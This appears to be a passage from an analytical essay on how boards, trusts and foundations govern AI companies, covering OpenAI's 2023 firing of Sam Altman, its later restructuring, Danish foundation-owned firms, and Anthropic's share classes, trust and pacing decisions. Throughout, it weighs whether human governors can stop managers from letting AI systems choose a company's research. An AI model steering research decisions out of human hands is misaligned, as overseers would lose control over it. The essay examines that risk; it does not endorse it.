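The second half of their charge is stronger, because the directors got the opposite of what they wanted. The directors could speak for the mission, but Unilever controlled the staff and the contracts. A guardian that tried to keep decisions with people could have the same problem if the managers who ran operations had already let an AI system make those decisions.

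### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI later set up a for-profit company to raise money. On November 17, 2023, that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

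Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble too. Investors came close to losing everything, and leading researchers whom they describe as safety-minded, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Both harms are open to question. The investors' loss never happened, and OpenAI has since become many times more valuable. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, has safety as its stated purpose, so its creation may not have harmed the mission the directors were defending.

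It is also unclear whether the directors acted for the sake of the mission. Safety was apparently part of the reason, according to Fried and Reiter. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review instead attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, the directors removed a chief executive they did not trust, as any board may, and the case is little evidence of how boards treat a mission. But the board that took over after Altman's return hired the law firm that conducted the review.

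Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not make the decision last. Investors had no votes to use against them. The pressure came from employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission.

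The threat worked because OpenAI could not build its models without those people. If AI does most of the research, a threat to resign will matter less. Guardians would then have less to fear from the staff, but the staff would be less able to stop managers from handing more decisions to AI.

### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Both powers appear in an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Fried and Reiter add that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security, whereas a benefit corporation's directors usually have to balance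 them against other interests.

Most of the doubts are about the people who hold these powers. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But with so many shared directors, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

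Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. If the committee is busy or unsure, the release goes ahead.

The agreement could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, so this protection is harder to remove than one that shareholders can remove by vote.

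The foundation's powers mainly cover safety and who sits on the board. If its committee considered OpenAI's research agents dangerous, it could order the company to stop using them. But if the agents seemed safe, the committee would have no obvious reason to object to the company letting them choose its research projects.

### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have had such guardians because they define them narrowly. They exclude companies with no outside investors, such as Bosch and Patagonia, and companies whose controlling foundation or trust has much the same goals as investors, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey.

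In Denmark, foundations control many of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes at Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of the equity. Other investors own the rest but cannot dismiss the foundation's board. Such foundations are mission guardians under the broader definition used here, and they are common.

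Danish companies owned by foundations have a far better record than Ben & Jerry's. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) found that they replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, which may explain part of the difference, but giving someone the power to overrule investors does not usually end in disaster.

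Fried and Reiter would answer that these foundations rarely need to overrule anyone, because a foundation that pays for medical research out of drug profits wants high profits, as investors do. A foundation that wanted an AI company to forgo a profitable model would be in a much harder position, and Denmark offers little evidence about that situation.

Novo Nordisk also shows how a foundation may react when rivals get ahead. By 2025 the company was losing ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their peak. The foundation wanted a more extensive change of directors than the board did. When they could not agree, the chair and six other directors left, and the head of the foundation became chair. Shareholders could not have forced the foundation to act, but it chose to make the company respond faster to a competitor. A foundation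 in that position might well press managers to use more AI.

The Danish evidence gives one reason to worry about OpenAI's shared directors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies performed better where the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by having different people on each board. The study measured financial performance rather than loyalty to a mission, but a board can hardly check a company's decisions independently if the same people made them.

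### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a public benefit corporation that must develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has five classes of shares, and two classes of one share each hold most of the power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
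|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

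The founders' share gives them control but no stake in the company. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so by the same ratio the founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% together. A decision that cost shareholders $1 billion would then cost the founders about $20 million, compared with $100 million today, and they would still have 50.1% of the votes.

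The founders can use that power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose the power once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders can choose the other three. It has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and who choose their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October.

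Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies its trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). A few days earlier, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) had said that the trust could stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through the directors it picks. If those directors let an AI system choose Anthropic's research projects, the trustees could replace them but could not reverse the decision themselves, and the new directors might arrive too late to reverse it.

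### Who can remove the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and consider it the main reason Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to suffer a breakdown. Shareholders could dismiss trustees who went too far, and knowing this would make the trustees more careful.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley and other lawyers who worked on the design, defends the same rule as a failsafe. The required majority was to grow over time, as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful. A blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that if enough shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, the trust might not be able to resist them when it matters.

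Outsiders could not settle the argument because the details were secret. As late as October 7, 2026, loops (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026) found no rule in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and presumed that the rule was in the unpublished trust agreement.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the prospectus, says the trust lasts until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. Holders of just over 15% could therefore block such a vote, and the founders have about 10%. If the rule counts all shares rather than votes cast, shareholders who don't vote would also help keep the trust in place. The summary mentions the 85% vote when it describes what happens after the founders' control ends, so it is unclear whether shareholders could hold the vote sooner.

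Investors would now find it very hard to remove the trust, but people inside Anthropic have an easier way to limit its power. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had also reported plans to make employees tie-breakers on some issues.

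The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. If the founders and the trust disagree about how much research to hand to AI, each side can count on choosing three directors, and the employees may decide who gets the seventh seat. Mowshowitz (2026) probably means this when concluding in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

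OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees can do something similar by voting. They might support human control, since they would be among the first people AI replaced. But they may also own shares that would gain from faster research, and they work for the founders every day.

The balance will change again when the founders leave. They can end their control ten years after the listing. Once their share is gone, Anthropic will have a staggered board. The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, and a hostile takeover would be as hard as it is now.

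### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that having no financial stake allows the trustees to balance the public's interests against shareholders'. Morley and colleagues call the trust an experiment. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, considers it one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also a gamble on the trustees' character. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

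Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. A fair answer for many decisions is that the trustees choose directors, which takes good judgment more than technical knowledge. That answer is weaker for research, because a trustee who cannot judge whether people still understand the work has to ask managers, who may have asked an AI system.

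### Why shielded companies still hand research to AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have automated much more of their own work, including research, than most companies have, even though few companies have less to fear from their shareholders. This suggests that shareholders are not the main reason companies delegate to AI.

A company can automate work without giving up control, but this is harder for an AI developer than for a washing machine maker. Anthropic's product comes out of its research, so an AI system that decided which experiments to run and how to train the next model would largely decide what the company sells, and so would be setting its direction.

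Anthropic appears to want more automation of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even so, this reasoning is very close to the competition argument, and it comes from a company that investors cannot control.

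Anthropic's spending helps to explain the pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash in October at $131 billion. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale. Together, the cash and proceeds cover less than a third of the commitments, which fall due over several years. Anthropic is profitable on some measures, but the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, will still need customers or new investors to provide most of the money.

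Some of Anthropic's suppliers have influence that does not depend on votes. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing and has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion under certain conditions. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for its use. A company that needs these suppliers' equipment and credit may have to listen to them. (Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might not mind if Anthropic slowed down.)

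But competition may not be the whole explanation, because the founders may believe in what they are doing. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. On that view, falling behind would harm the mission as well as the business, so a trustee who took the mission seriously could support handing research to AI as fast as rivals do. Trusts and foundations protect human control only if the people running them think the mission requires it, and Anthropic's stated purpose does not specify who should make the company's decisions.

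Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good in any case. They expect that if one of these companies gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, a company without guardians will take it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but regarded further steps as useless unless the whole industry took them. About a month later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

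He also announced an experiment that relates more directly to delegation. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

Both decisions came less than two weeks after the company went public. The chief executive of a widely held company might have hesitated to announce a delay so soon after taking investors' money, and Amodei had much less reason to hesitate. But Anthropic's investors showed little sign of wanting to punish him. On December 4 the shares stood about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune. The delay is therefore good evidence that a company protected from investors can choose to slow down, but not that it needed the protection to do so. Since Amodei announced the delay rather than the trust, it may also be better evidence about founder control than about control by a trust.

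The six-week delay probably gained little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be so small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals have not agreed to wait. A defender could fairly argue that the delay is for making the next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure.

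How much the 14-day wait slows Anthropic's research depends on how much each new model helps. Suppose Anthropic gets a new model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. Without the wait, 60 days with the new model would produce as much research as 72 days with the old one. With the wait, researchers would use the old model for 14 days and the new one for 46, producing as much as about 69 days with the old one. Anthropic would lose about 4% of its research output and reach a goal two years away roughly a month late.

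A month's delay could matter if a rival were close behind, but a company with Anthropic's revenue could probably survive it. In return, people would have two weeks to examine each model before it began to influence the design of the next. The wait does not limit what a model may do afterward, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.
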